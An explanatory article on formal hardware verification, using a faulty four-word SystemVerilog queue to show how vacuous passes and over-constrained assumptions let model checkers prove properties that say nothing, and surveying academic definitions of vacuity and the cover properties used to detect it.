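# Vacuous passes and over-constrained assumptions in formal hardware verification

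## What a formal proof about a circuit says, and two ways it can say too little

Formal verification of hardware uses mathematical proof to check that a digital circuit behaves as its specification requires. Engineers apply it before manufacture, while the circuit exists only as text in a language such as SystemVerilog. The text describes the design at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means it specifies the values the circuit stores and how they change on each clock tick. Engineers add properties that this design under test must satisfy, and a program called a model checker tries either to prove that each property holds in every possible run of the circuit or to refute it.

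A design can pass such a proof and still be wrong. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Formal verification's greatest bloopers*, discusses real cases in which a "formally proven" design turned out to contain errors. The proofs missed them because engineers misused the property language, ignored part of the problem, or relied on implicit or misunderstood assumptions. Most such failures are either vacuous passes or cases of over-constraint. A vacuous pass is a proof that succeeds even though part of the property has no effect on the result, typically because the situation the property describes never arises. Over-constraint means that the engineer has excluded from the proof some behaviour that the circuit's real surroundings can produce, and the excluded behaviour may include every run in which the circuit fails. The tool makes no logical error in either case, so the result looks like any other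 proof.

### A queue without a check for full

A queue stores words and releases the oldest first. The example circuit is a queue that holds up to four words. A signal called `push` adds a word, a signal called `pop` removes one, and a three-bit counter, `count`, starts at 0 and records how many words the queue holds. The specification requires the queue to drop a push that arrives when it is full, unless a pop arrives in the same clock cycle and makes room. It also requires the queue to ignore a pop when it is empty.

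Here is the part of the RTL that maintains the counter, with a fault in it:

```systemverilog
module queue (input clk, input rst, input push, input pop);
  reg [2:0] count = 0;

  wire do_pop  = pop && count != 0;
  wire do_push = push;   // should be: push && (count != 4 || pop)

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) count <= 0;
    else     count <= count + do_push - do_pop;
endmodule
```

The designer included a check for an empty queue but forgot to check for a full one. The counter has three bits and can hold 0 to 7, so it can go past 4. A fifth push without a pop takes it to 5, but storage has no room for the fifth word. After eight pushes without a pop, the counter wraps to 0, the value that indicates an empty queue.

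### The statements an engineer writes

SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), the property sublanguage of SystemVerilog, needs only a few forms for everything that follows. Two assertions and two cover properties describe the queue:

```systemverilog
P1: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      push && !pop && count == 4 |=> count == 4);

P2: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
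      count <= 4);

C1: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      count == 4);

C2: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      push && !pop && count == 4);
```

The keyword `assert` marks an obligation on the design. P1 requires that a push into a full queue, without a pop, leaves the count at 4. P2 requires that the count never exceeds 4. The phrase `@(posedge clk)` makes the tool evaluate the property at each rising edge of the clock, and `disable iff (rst)` suspends it while the reset signal is active, because values during reset carry no meaning. (A reset signal stuck in its active position would therefore suspend every one of these checks for good.)

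The arrow in P1 is an implication. The antecedent, on its left, is the triggering condition. The consequent, on its right, must hold one cycle later; the variant `|->` requires it in the same cycle. As in ordinary logic, an implication holds automatically whenever its antecedent is false, so P1 holds in any cycle where the queue is half empty.

A `cover` statement instead directs the tool to find at least one run in which the stated event happens. For C1 the event is a full queue, and for C2 it is a push into a full queue. Engelhardt explains in *Assertion Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development* that this is internally the same as asserting the inverse. The tool tries to prove that the event never happens, and the counterexample is the run the engineer wanted.

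The remaining keyword, `assume`, takes the same kind of property, but the tool treats it as given. According to YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog*, part of the manual for the open-source verification tool SymbiYosys (SBY), all the assumptions hold in any run that the solver produces. The proof therefore excludes runs that violate an assumption. Engineers need assumptions because most circuits work correctly only if their neighbours follow some protocol, and the tool would otherwise try inputs that no neighbour would send. But a formal tool does not check whether an assumption is true. YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions* warns of this and calls the modelling of assumptions one of the most error-prone tasks in formal verification.

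### How the tool searches

In simulation, a person or a random generator chooses a sequence of inputs, and the simulator computes the one run that results while the properties act as monitors on it. Counting only `push` and `pop`, the queue has four possible input combinations per cycle, which makes 4²⁰ sequences over 20 cycles, about 1.1 trillion. A model checker covers all of them by treating the inputs as unknowns, with no testbench to supply the stimulus. The constraints, meaning everything that narrows the inputs, then determine which states the design can reach, as Nordstrom (2016) stresses in *Don't over-constrain in formal property verification (FPV) flows*.

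The most common search method is bounded model checking, and *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) sets out its standard form. Let I(s₀) state that s₀ is an initial state, let T(s, s′) state that the circuit can step from s to s′ in one clock cycle, and let P(s) state that the property holds in s. For a given number of steps k, the tool passes this formula to a solver:

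I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

The solver looks for values that make every part true at once. If such values exist, they describe a counterexample, which is a run that starts correctly, follows the circuit's rules at every step and ends in a violation. If none exist, no run violates the property after exactly k steps, and the tool raises k by one.

For P2 and the faulty queue, the formula has no solution for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. At k = 5 the solver finds this run:

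| Cycle | push | pop | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | any | any | 5 |

The same run violates P1, because P1's antecedent holds in cycle 4 and the count is 5 one cycle later. Checking either assertion will reveal the fault if nothing interferes with the search.

That depends on how the designer wrote the counter. YosysHQ's *Getting started* includes a similar demonstration with a 16-word queue, in which one task switches off the code that handles a full or empty queue. The assertion that the count stays within the limit still passes, because the counter's own logic cannot exceed the limit. The assertion that fails compares the count with the distance between the write and read addresses. An engineer who had written only the first assertion would have proved it without any assumptions, and the queue would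 still have been broken.

### Bounded proofs, full proofs and liveness

A search that stops at some k yields a bounded proof, and its value depends on k. If the tool examines only cycles 0 to 4 of the faulty queue, P2 passes. SBY considers 20 cycles by default, according to YosysHQ's *Reference for .sby file format*. That is more than enough for four words, but a 100-word queue with the same missing check needs 101 pushes to fail, so a 20-cycle search would miss the bug. Bounded results are not rare. In the case study of *The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification*, more than 80% of the properties were bounded, and the engineers generated cover properties to learn how many cycles a run needs to reach the interesting parts of the design.

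A full proof covers runs of any length, and one way to obtain it is induction. The tool first shows that the property holds in the opening cycles, then that whenever it holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. For P2 and the repaired queue, k = 1 is enough because the repaired logic cannot go from any count up to 4 to a count of 5. When the second part fails, SBY may return UNKNOWN, because the k cycles leading to the violation may start in a state that no real run reaches.

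P1 and P2 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) defines a safety property as one where every violating run begins with a finite sequence of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The first six cycles in the table above show this for P2. Katoen also points out that a system can easily satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, a queue that ignored every push would always satisfy both P1 and P2.

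Liveness properties fill this gap by requiring that something good eventually happens, such as an arbiter eventually granting every request (`req |=> s_eventually gnt` in SVA). No finite run can refute them, since the good event could still happen later. They are harder to prove and can also be weaker than they sound. YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS* gives the example of a design that deadlocks until a 64-bit counter overflows. This design satisfies the liveness property but in practice never recovers. The FAQ recommends replacing liveness with a deadline in almost every case, which makes the requirement a safety property again.

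### Why an assumption can only remove runs

Write R for the set of all runs that the design can make from its initial state when its inputs are free. Write A for the set of runs that obey the assumptions in force, and P for the set of runs that a property permits. Katoen's definition of satisfaction is plain set inclusion: a system satisfies a property exactly when all its observable behaviours lie inside the property. So a tool that proves P under the assumptions A has established

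R ∩ A ⊆ P.

If we add another assumption, which the runs in B obey, the remaining runs are R ∩ A ∩ B. This set is a subset of R ∩ A, which is a subset of P, so every proven assertion stays proven. Katoen states the general theorem that one system's behaviours are a subset of another's if and only if every property that holds for the second, whether safety or liveness, also holds for the first.

A cover property behaves differently, because intersecting with B can make a reachable one unreachable. The event C is reachable when R ∩ A ∩ C contains at least one run, and intersecting with B may remove every such run.

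The solver's formula leads to the same result. Each assumption joins it as a further condition on every cycle, and extra conditions can never give a solution to a formula that had none. They can only take solutions away, whether the solution is a counterexample to an assertion or the run that reaches a cover property. (All of this concerns what is true of the design. A particular engine may still run out of time on either version of the problem.)

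Adding assumptions can therefore turn a failing assertion into a proven one, but never the reverse. If no run obeys all the assumptions, R ∩ A is empty. The empty set is a subset of every P, so the tool could prove any assertion, even that the count is 2 and 3 at the same time.

Engineers still have good reasons to add assumptions. Keng, Qin and colleagues note in *Automated Debugging of Missing Assumptions* that a user who gets a counterexample typically does not know whether the cause is a design bug, a badly written assertion or a missing assumption. If an assumption is missing, adding it is the correct repair. Assumptions can also make a proof faster. ZipCPU's *Aggregating verified modules together* (2018) explains that the difficulty of the search grows roughly exponentially with the number of possibilities in the design, and each assumption reduces that number. YosysHQ's *FAQs relating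 to SBY* likens fixing more and more of the inputs to moving a slider from a full proof towards a specific test case. Once every input is fixed, the engineer is only simulating that test case, but the tool still prints PASS.

### The same fault under three sets of assumptions

Suppose the engineer looks at the five pushes in the counterexample and decides that no sensible sender would push into a full queue. The natural response is an assumption, A1:

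```systemverilog
A1: assume property (@(posedge clk) !(push && count == 4));
```

The counter can now go no higher than 4, which reduces its reachable values from eight to five. The tool reports P2 as proven, even though the RTL has not changed.

A1 might be true of one particular sender, but it contradicts the purpose of this queue. The specification defines what must happen on a push into a full queue, and that rule would be pointless if such a push could never occur. The blog ZipCPU (2018) shows the same kind of assumption in a module named Skynet, which has an output that must never signal the killing of all humans. The proof passes once an assumption excludes a single 32-bit input value, but the parent module, Cyberdyne, contains no logic at all, so nothing in it prevents that value from reaching Skynet.

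The next assumption, A2, looks like a slip by somebody who numbers the four places from 0 to 3 and takes 3 to mean full:

```systemverilog
A2: assume property (@(posedge clk) !(push && count == 3));
```

A2, with or without A1, keeps the counter between 0 and 3, so the queue never fills. P2 passes again, this time with a margin.

The last example is a pair of contradictory assumptions, one that `push` is high in every cycle and another that it is low in every cycle. No run is legal under this pair, not even for one cycle. Nobody would write the two next to each other, but assumptions in a large project are spread out. Siemens, which sells the formal tool Questa PropCheck, observes that as constraints grow from dozens to hundreds, a single engineer can no longer envision all their overlaps.

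| Assumptions | Reachable counts | P1 | P2 | C1: queue full | C2: push when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 7 (eight) | fails | fails | reached | reached |
| A1 | 0 to 4 (five) | proven | proven | reached | unreachable |
| A2 | 0 to 3 (four) | proven | proven | unreachable | unreachable |
| push always, push never | no legal run | proven | proven | unreachable | unreachable |

The circuit has so few states that a model checker can visit them all. Plain induction would return UNKNOWN for P2 under A2 alone, because a count of 4 satisfies P2 and A2 permits a push at that count, which raises it to 5 and violates P2. Induction fails here even though no run reaches 4. With A1 added, it succeeds.

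Many tools stop before reaching the result in the last row. Cadence, another vendor of design software, shows a run in which its tool detects conflicting constraints, lists the ones involved and stops with an error. SBY has a similar test, which the user can switch off, to confirm that at least one run of each length obeys all the assumptions. Neither safeguard helps with A1 or A2, because each still allows legal runs of every length, such as the one in which nobody ever pushes.

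A more trustworthy prover would not help either. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that at the 2024 hardware model checking competition, every tool had to supply a certificate with each result, either a failing run for a refuted property or a specially built circuit for a proven one. The certificates support constraints, so a valid certificate for P2 under A1 would confirm that P2 holds in the runs that A1 permits, which was not in doubt.

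### An idle property and a missing environment

P1 and P2 both pass under A1, for different reasons. P1 applies only when a push arrives at a full queue, which A1 forbids, so its antecedent is false in every cycle of every run that A1 allows. The proof would still succeed if the consequent were `count == 7` or anything else.

P2 has no antecedent, so the tool evaluates it in every cycle outside reset. The counter takes five different values in those cycles and reaches the bound. The tighter property `count <= 3` fails under A1, so the bound matters, and the design does respect it in the runs that remain. An engineer who examined P2 alone for signs of vacuity would find none, because the problem is in the set of runs to which the tool applied it.

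A1 causes both problems, but each can occur without the other. If we remove every assumption but mistype P1's antecedent as `push && !push && count == 4`, the antecedent can never be true, and P1 passes on the faulty queue even though the inputs are entirely free. Siemens describes this mistake, combining a signal with its own complement, as the most common form of the problem, and says it escapes notice because signals pass through layers of logic and change names on the way. A vacuous pass can also occur without a typing error. *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (Simmonds, Davies and colleagues) gives the example of a property that every request is eventually acknowledged, which holds in an environment that never generates a request.

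With the mistyped P1 and free inputs, P2 still fails after five pushes, so the engineer learns of the fault. Under A1, no assertion about the counter can reveal it, because the missing check matters only in runs that include a push into a full queue, which A1 excludes. ZipCPU (2018), a list of bugs that formal methods found in an open-source processor, includes a similar fault in the properties themselves. A careless assumption inside a bus arbiter kept anyone from fully verifying the arbiter while the assumption was in place. The engineer can fix the mistyped antecedent by correcting one property, but must either remove A1 or show that the real sender obeys it.

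## What counts as a vacuous pass

Under A1, P1 passes because nothing is pushed into a full queue. Most engineers would call that pass vacuous without needing a definition, but a tool needs one. Researchers have proposed several definitions since 1994, and they disagree about which part of a property must affect the result. The same proof can therefore be vacuous under one definition and not under another, so an engineer who sees "vacuous" in a tool's report has to know which definition the tool uses.

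### An antecedent that never occurs

Beatty and Bryant described the simplest case in 1994, in work on verifying a microprocessor, and called it antecedent failure. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, state it formally. A property of the form

AG(p → q)

suffers from antecedent failure in a design if no reachable state of the design satisfies p. The capital letters belong to temporal logic, the notation of most papers on vacuity. A means "on every run", G means "in every cycle", F means "in this cycle or some later one", and X means "in the next cycle". If *full* abbreviates `count == 4`, P1 becomes

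AG(push ∧ ¬pop ∧ full → AX full).

An engineer can test for antecedent failure by writing a cover property that repeats the antecedent. C2 does this for P1, and under A1 the tool reports C2 as unreachable. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2003 paper by Armoni, Fix and colleagues from Intel and two universities, described these hand-written checks as the prevailing practice in industry and as rather unsystematic. The checks work only if someone writes one for every implication and copies the antecedent correctly.

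The definition also applies only to implications. The property A[busy U done], where U means "until", requires `busy` to stay high until `done` rises. If `done` is already high in the first cycle of every run, the property holds whatever `busy` does, but the definition doesn't cover this case because the property has no antecedent to test.

### A companion formula and its counterexample

In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's Haifa lab, published a definition that covers such cases. A property passes vacuously if it holds and some part of it could be replaced with any other formula without making the property fail.

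To make this checkable, the IBM group restricted the language to w-ACTL, a subset of ACTL. ACTL is the set of temporal formulas that make claims only about all runs, never about the existence of a run. In w-ACTL, at most one operand of each two-operand operator counts as interesting, and the other is a plain condition on the current state. Following the interesting operands inward from the outermost operator leads to one smallest part, and the tool has to test only that part.

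The test consists of a second formula, a companion to the original. The tool replaces the smallest interesting part by false (or by true, if that part stands under a negation) and checks the result on the same design. For P1 the companion is

AG(push ∧ ¬pop ∧ full → AX false).

Every cycle has a successor, so AX false can never hold. The companion is therefore true only if no push without a pop ever arrives at a full queue. Given that P1 holds, this is exactly the case in which it passes vacuously. The companion passes under A1, so P1 passes vacuously under that assumption.

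On the repaired queue with free inputs, the companion fails and the model checker prints a counterexample. Four pushes fill the queue, a fifth arrives while the count is 4, and one cycle later the count is still 4. This run violates the companion but satisfies P1 non-vacuously. The IBM group called such a run an interesting witness. A successful proof normally produces no run, so the witness gives the engineer an example to compare with the specification.

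Papers after 1997 use the term "witness formula" in different senses. Armoni and colleagues use it for a formula that must hold for the pass to be non-vacuous. For the property that every request eventually gets a grant, their formula states that some run contains a request. The companion above is the negation of this formula, so checking either one gives the same information.

The 1997 paper reports from experience that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Later work often repeats the figure, including papers by Gurfinkel and Chechik, by Armoni and colleagues, and by Ball and Kupferman (*Vacuity in Testing*). It summarises experience at one company in the 1990s, without the number of designs or properties, a range around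 the 20%, or the counting method. It also covers only first runs, when engineers are still correcting both the properties and the environment. The rate at the end of a project could be far lower, and the paper doesn't estimate it. The figure is good evidence that vacuous passes were common enough for a working group to build a tool against them, but weak evidence for any particular rate today.

The claim that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem has held up less well. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) reports that, according to published studies, verification engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. Ben-David also co-wrote the 1997 paper. The change is largely due to the broadening of the definition of vacuity.

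### Replacing any part by anything

Kupferman and Vardi removed the restriction to w-ACTL in work from 1999, which they published in journal form in 2003. Let φ be a property that holds in a design M, let ψ be one part of φ, and write φ[ψ ← ξ] for the formula that results from putting ξ in the place of ψ. The part ψ does not affect φ in M if

M satisfies φ[ψ ← ξ] for every formula ξ.

The property passes vacuously if it contains at least one such part. This definition applies the IBM group's idea to every part of the property, in a much richer logic.

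There are infinitely many formulas ξ, so a tool cannot try them all, but it can avoid having to by using polarity. A part has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations and negative if it is under an odd number. An implication p → q is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q, so everything in an antecedent is under one extra negation.

Suppose ψ occurs once and has positive polarity. Making ψ true in fewer cycles can only make φ harder to satisfy, so φ is hardest to satisfy when ψ is never true. If φ still holds when ψ is replaced by the constant false, it also holds when ψ is replaced by any other ξ. For negative polarity, the hardest replacement is the constant true. One additional proof for each occurrence is therefore enough to cover every ξ.

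Ball and Kupferman give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged", written as G(¬req ∨ F ack). The acknowledgement has positive polarity, and replacing it with false leaves G ¬req, which holds only if there are no requests. The request is negated, and replacing it with true leaves GF ack, which requires acknowledgements to keep coming forever, even without requests. If either formula holds, the original property is vacuous under the definition, because of the acknowledgement in the first case and the request in the second.

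A design that produces acknowledgements without requests may well be faulty, but P1 shows that a correct design can raise the same kind of alarm. P1 has four conditions, and the table gives the result of replacing each in turn.

| Condition replaced | What the property then requires | Repaired queue, no assumptions | Faulty queue under A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push`, by true | A full queue stays full if no pop arrives | holds | holds |
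| `!pop`, by true | A full queue stays full if a push arrives | holds | holds |
| `count == 4` in the antecedent, by true | Every push without a pop leaves the count at 4 | fails | fails |
| `count == 4` in the consequent, by false | No push without a pop ever meets a full queue | fails | holds |

Taken literally, the definition counts P1's pass on the repaired queue as vacuous, even with no assumptions. A full queue stops being full only if a pop arrives without a push, so either `push` or `!pop` is enough to rule that out, and the other condition is redundant. If we drop both, the property fails. The engineer learns that two shorter, stronger properties also hold, which may be worth knowing, but nothing is wrong with the circuit, the property or the environment. Only replacing the consequent distinguishes the good proof from the worthless one.

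Armoni and colleagues saw both kinds of alarm at Intel. They found vacuity checks effective mostly where an important part of the model was missing, either because assumptions excluded it or because logic had been removed to make the proof feasible. In other cases the checks found redundant parts of the specification. Their paper lists seven properties from real processor designs. Four of them had at least one part with no effect, and in one, named `nested start`, 13 of the 22 parts tested had no effect. The seven were chosen to illustrate running times, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such parts are, but a single property can produce many alarms under the general definition.

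Checks of this kind have since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls AI agents. *Bounded Loops* borrows the term "vacuity" from hardware verification.

### A signal that appears twice

The argument from polarity needs a part with one polarity, and many ordinary properties contain a signal that has both. Consider an error flag that must stay set once it is set:

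```systemverilog
err |=> err
```

The flag occurs negatively on the left of the implication and positively on the right. Replacing both occurrences with true gives "true implies true", and replacing both with false gives "false implies false". Both hold in every design, so a tool that substituted constants would report every such property as vacuous, even though keeping the flag set is a real obligation. Operators such as exclusive-or cause the same problem even when a signal occurs only once, because a ⊕ b expands to a formula that contains a both with and without a negation. Armoni and colleagues wanted to handle such properties in ForSpec, Intel's property language.

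They changed what it means to vary a part. Where the earlier definitions replace ψ by other formulas, theirs replaces it by a new signal x whose value may be anything in any cycle:

ψ does not affect φ in M if M satisfies ∀x. φ[ψ ← x].

In this formula, x ranges over every possible sequence of zeros and ones along a run. A tool can check it by adding one unconstrained variable to the model. For the error flag, the resulting property is `x |=> x`, which fails when x is high in one cycle and low in the next, so the flag affects whether the property holds. The paper calls this trace vacuity because x can take any values along a trace, or run.

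Trace vacuity and the definition by formulas give different results for the property "`err` implies `err` in the next cycle" when `err` never changes and is the design's only signal. Any formula ξ about `err`, now and in the future, then has the same value in every cycle. So "ξ implies ξ in the next cycle" holds for every ξ, and the property is vacuous under the definition by formulas. It is not vacuous under trace vacuity, because the x that replaces `err` need not be constant. Adding a toggling signal q changes the result under the definition by formulas, even though q has no connection with `err` and `err` behaves as before. The formula q can now replace `err`, and "q implies q in the next cycle" fails, so the property is no longer vacuous.

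Under the definition by formulas, whether a property is vacuous also depends on the language the properties are written in. In an example from Gurfinkel and Chechik, p is high only in cycle 0 of every run, and nothing changes after that. The property is that if q holds in cycle 1, it also holds in cycle 2. Any formula about only the present and the future has the same value in both cycles, so the property stays true whichever formula replaces q, and it is vacuous. If the language also has an operator for "in the previous cycle", q can be replaced with "p held in the previous cycle", which is true in cycle 1 and false in cycle 2. This replacement makes the property false, so the property is no longer vacuous. SVA has such an operator, `$past`.

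The two definitions should seldom give different results on a real chip, because a large design has thousands of signals that toggle independently, and one of them will nearly always break the property if it is breakable. The more practical argument for trace vacuity is that a tool can decide it with roughly as much computation as checking the property itself. Armoni and colleagues knew of no decision procedure for the definition by formulas when a part has both polarities.

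They also recommend testing each occurrence of a repeated part separately, as well as all of them together. In P1, for example, `count == 4` appears twice. If the tool replaces both occurrences with x while A1 is in force, the new property fails after a single push into an empty queue, with x high in one cycle and low in the next, so the tool treats `count == 4` as relevant. If it replaces only the occurrence in the consequent with false, the property holds and the tool reports the vacuity. A tool that only tested all occurrences together would flag `push` and `!pop`, as it does for the repaired queue, but would not show that the consequent has no effect.

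Armoni and colleagues describe such a case from an Intel design. A wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at a constant value, and a property named `two_consecutive` passed. The vacuity was visible only in one occurrence of a repeated expression.

Gurfinkel and Chechik extended this work to branching-time logic, whose formulas can refer to the choices open to a design at a given moment as well as to single runs. For example, AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p) requires that in every state, all possible next states agree on p. Gurfinkel and Chechik compare a one-state design with a copy in which that state appears twice. The two behave identically and satisfy the same ordinary temporal formulas. But if the x that replaces p labels states, the property is vacuous in the one-state design and not in the copy, where x can hold in one successor and not the other. Their solution, called robust or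 bisimulation vacuity, counts a part as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in the given design and in every design with equivalent behaviour. For linear-time properties, this is the same as trace vacuity. SVA is linear-time, so the refinement changes nothing for the assertions in the queue example.

### A trigger that starts but never completes

Many SVA antecedents span several cycles. The next assertion for the queue describes two pushes in a row, the first of which fills the queue. `##1` means "one cycle later".

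```systemverilog
P3: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      (count == 3 && push && !pop) ##1 (push && !pop)
      |=> count == 4);
```

With free inputs, P3 fails on the faulty queue because the second push takes the count to 5. Under A1, P3 passes because its trigger can never complete. A push can arrive when the count is 3 and match the trigger's first step, but the count is then 4 and A1 forbids the next push. An engineer who writes a cover property for the first step alone will see the tool reach it and may wrongly conclude that P3 is active.

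Ben-David and colleagues call this temporal antecedent failure and propose it as the form of vacuity that tools should report. In their experience, it always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. The 1997 paper had made the same claim about vacuity in general. A tool using their definition would not report the redundant `push` in P1, because P1's trigger does complete on the repaired queue.

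To check a multi-cycle property, a tool builds an automaton, a state machine that records how much of the sequence has matched. For P3 under A1, the automaton reaches the state "first push seen" but never "second push seen". Ben-David and colleagues show how to detect vacuity from this automaton with a negligible increase in running time. They also introduce a "vacuity explanation", which gives the reason for the failure as well as the verdict. A useful explanation for P3 would point to the second push, which would lead an engineer to A1 faster than being told only that the antecedent never occurs.

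The narrower definition is more relevant, but it doesn't cover consequents that are too weak, such as `count <= 7` for a three-bit counter. The general definition covers some of them, such as "a or b" where a alone always holds.

### The standard's rule for a single attempt

IEEE 1800, the standard that defines SystemVerilog, also uses the word "vacuous", but applies it to a single evaluation attempt rather than a whole proof. An assertion such as P1 starts a new attempt at every rising clock edge. YosysHQ cites clause 16.14.8, "Nonvacuous evaluations", for the rule that classifies these attempts, with a formal version in annex F.

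An attempt to evaluate an implication is non-vacuous only if the antecedent matches and the evaluation of the consequent is also non-vacuous. In the nested implication "if a, then if b, then c", an attempt is therefore vacuous when a occurs but b does not. Every attempt to evaluate a plain condition, such as the one in P2, is non-vacuous. A non-vacuous attempt succeeds non-vacuously if the property evaluates to true. If reset interrupts an attempt through `disable iff`, the attempt counts as disabled, which is neither a success nor a failure.

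Engineers sometimes disagree about which properties can pass vacuously. In *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, a thread on the forum of the Verification Academy training site, dave_59 (2018) wrote that vacuity applies only to implication properties. A reply corrected this, citing the 2012 edition of the standard. A `case` property selects one of several properties according to the value of an expression, and if no item matches and there is no default, the attempt passes vacuously. The reply added that each item can be rewritten as an implication, so the operator has an implication built in even without an arrow in the code.

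Vacuous attempts are normal. In the run that fills the repaired queue with four pushes and then tries a fifth, P1 starts an attempt in each of cycles 0 to 4. The first four are vacuous because the queue is not yet full, and only the attempt in cycle 4 tests anything. The proof as a whole has antecedent failure only if every attempt in every legal run is vacuous. A simulator can classify attempts only in the runs it executes, so a log that shows nothing but vacuous successes may just mean that the tests never filled the queue.

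Ball and Kupferman call these two situations strong and weak vacuity. Strong vacuity depends only on the system and its specification, and means that some behaviour the engineer expected cannot happen. Weak vacuity depends on the set of tests, and means that either there is strong vacuity or more tests are needed. They write about testing, but a bounded proof leaves the same ambiguity. P1's antecedent cannot hold before cycle 4, even with free inputs, so every attempt in a search over cycles 0 to 3 is vacuous. The result would be the same whether the queue could fill in cycle 4 or could never fill.

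### Properties without an antecedent

P2 has no trigger, so antecedent failure and temporal antecedent failure do not apply to it. The general definition does apply, because the tool can replace the whole condition with false. The resulting property holds only if no legal run has a cycle outside reset, so for P2 this test detects only contradictory assumptions or a reset that never ends.

The result also depends on how the engineer writes the condition. The following assertion means the same as P2:

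```systemverilog
P2b: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      count < 4 || count == 4);
```

Under A2 the queue never holds more than three words, so P2b still passes when the tool replaces `count == 4` with false, and the tool reports a vacuous pass. It doesn't report one for P2, because P2 has no separate part for a full queue. The table shows how the tests divide the examples. In it, "trigger never completes" covers both forms of antecedent failure.

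| Proof | Trigger never completes | Some part has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| P1, faulty queue, A1 | alarm | alarm |
| P3, faulty queue, A1 | alarm | alarm |
| P1, repaired queue, no assumptions | no alarm | alarm (redundant condition) |
| P2, faulty queue, push always and push never | no trigger to test | alarm |
| P2b, faulty queue, A2 | no trigger to test | alarm |
| P2, faulty queue, A2 | no trigger to test | no alarm |
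| P2 or P2b, faulty queue, A1 | no trigger to test | no alarm |

Rewriting P2 does not help under A1, because the queue still fills. Both halves of P2b matter, since replacing either one makes the property fail. All the definitions compare the property with altered versions of itself over the same set of runs, and no change to P2 can restore the runs that A1 excludes.

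## Checking an assertion for vacuity and reading the result

To find out whether P1's trigger ever occurs, an engineer asks the tool for a run in which it does. Each implication needs two cover properties. One repeats the antecedent, as C2 does for P1. The other, here C3, adds the consequent in the cycle where the assertion requires it:

```systemverilog
C3: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
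      (push && !pop && count == 4) ##1 (count == 4));
```

C2 and C3 use the same clock and the same `disable iff` as P1. Without `disable iff (rst)`, the tool could satisfy C2 with a push into the full queue during reset, when P1 is disabled.

The table gives the results, with C1 (a full queue) for comparison. Each number is the earliest cycle in which the tool can complete the event.

| Design and assumptions | C1: full | C2: trigger | C3: trigger and consequent | P1 |
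|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty queue, none | reached (4) | reached (4) | unreachable | fails |
| Repaired queue, none | reached (4) | reached (4) | reached (5) | proven |
| Either queue, A1 | reached (4) | unreachable | unreachable | proven |
| Either queue, A2 | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | proven |

In the first row, C3 is unreachable even though the trigger occurs, so every push into a full queue breaks the rule. The faulty and repaired queues give identical results under A1 and A2, so the covers can't reveal whether the fault is present, but they show that P1 would have passed either way.

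C1 distinguishes A1 from A2 because the queue can still fill under A1. Covering the other parts of the trigger narrows the cause further. Under A1, the tool can reach `push`, `!pop` and `count == 4` separately, but not `push && count == 4`, which A1 forbids.

An antecedent that spans several cycles needs a cover for each prefix. P3, the assertion about two pushes in a row, has two:

```systemverilog
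C4: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      count == 3 && push && !pop);

C5: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      (count == 3 && push && !pop) ##1 (push && !pop));
```

With unconstrained inputs, the tool reaches both C4 and C5. Under A1 it reaches C4 but not C5, so something blocks the second push. Under A2 it can't reach even C4, because A2 forbids the first push.

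An assertion's pass count in simulation can't replace these covers, because it may include vacuous passes. In *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, one engineer's coverage report showed about 22,000 hits for an assertion that should have had fewer than ten, and the engineer concluded that the tool was counting vacuous passes.

### Reached, unreachable or undetermined

When the tool reaches a cover, it prints a legal run as a witness, and one such run is enough to rule out antecedent failure. The engineer should still read the witness, because it can expose an error in the setup. C2 needs four pushes first, so its witness can't be complete before cycle 4. If the RTL gave the counter no initial value and the setup applied no reset, the tool could start the counter at 4 and reach C2 in cycle 0, and the cover would still count as reached.

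A witness also shows only that one such run exists. If an assumption forbids every pop, the tool still reaches C2 and C3 on the repaired queue, because their shortest witnesses contain no pops. But the proof of P1 then covers no run in which the queue fills, drains and fills again.

If the tool proves a cover unreachable, no legal run of any length contains the event. For C2, this means the proof of P1 gives no evidence about how the design handles a full queue. The unreachability result depends on the assumptions in force, just as the proof of P1 does.

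The third outcome is that the tool searches up to its bound, finds no run and can't prove that none exists. Suppose a queue holds 100 words and the tool searches only 20 cycles for covers. The trigger can't occur before cycle 100, so the cover corresponding to C2 stays undetermined. P1 may still have a full proof, because induction doesn't need to fill the queue from empty. The engineer would get the same results, "proven" and "undetermined", from the repaired queue with free inputs and from the faulty queue under A1. Both proofs are valid, but only the first shows that P1 holds when the queue is full, and the engineer can't tell from the results which case applies.

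If P1 has only a bounded proof over the same 20 cycles, the result is less uncertain but worse, because the proof tested nothing. Simmonds and colleagues therefore define vacuity relative to the bound, so a property can be vacuous at one bound but not at a larger one.

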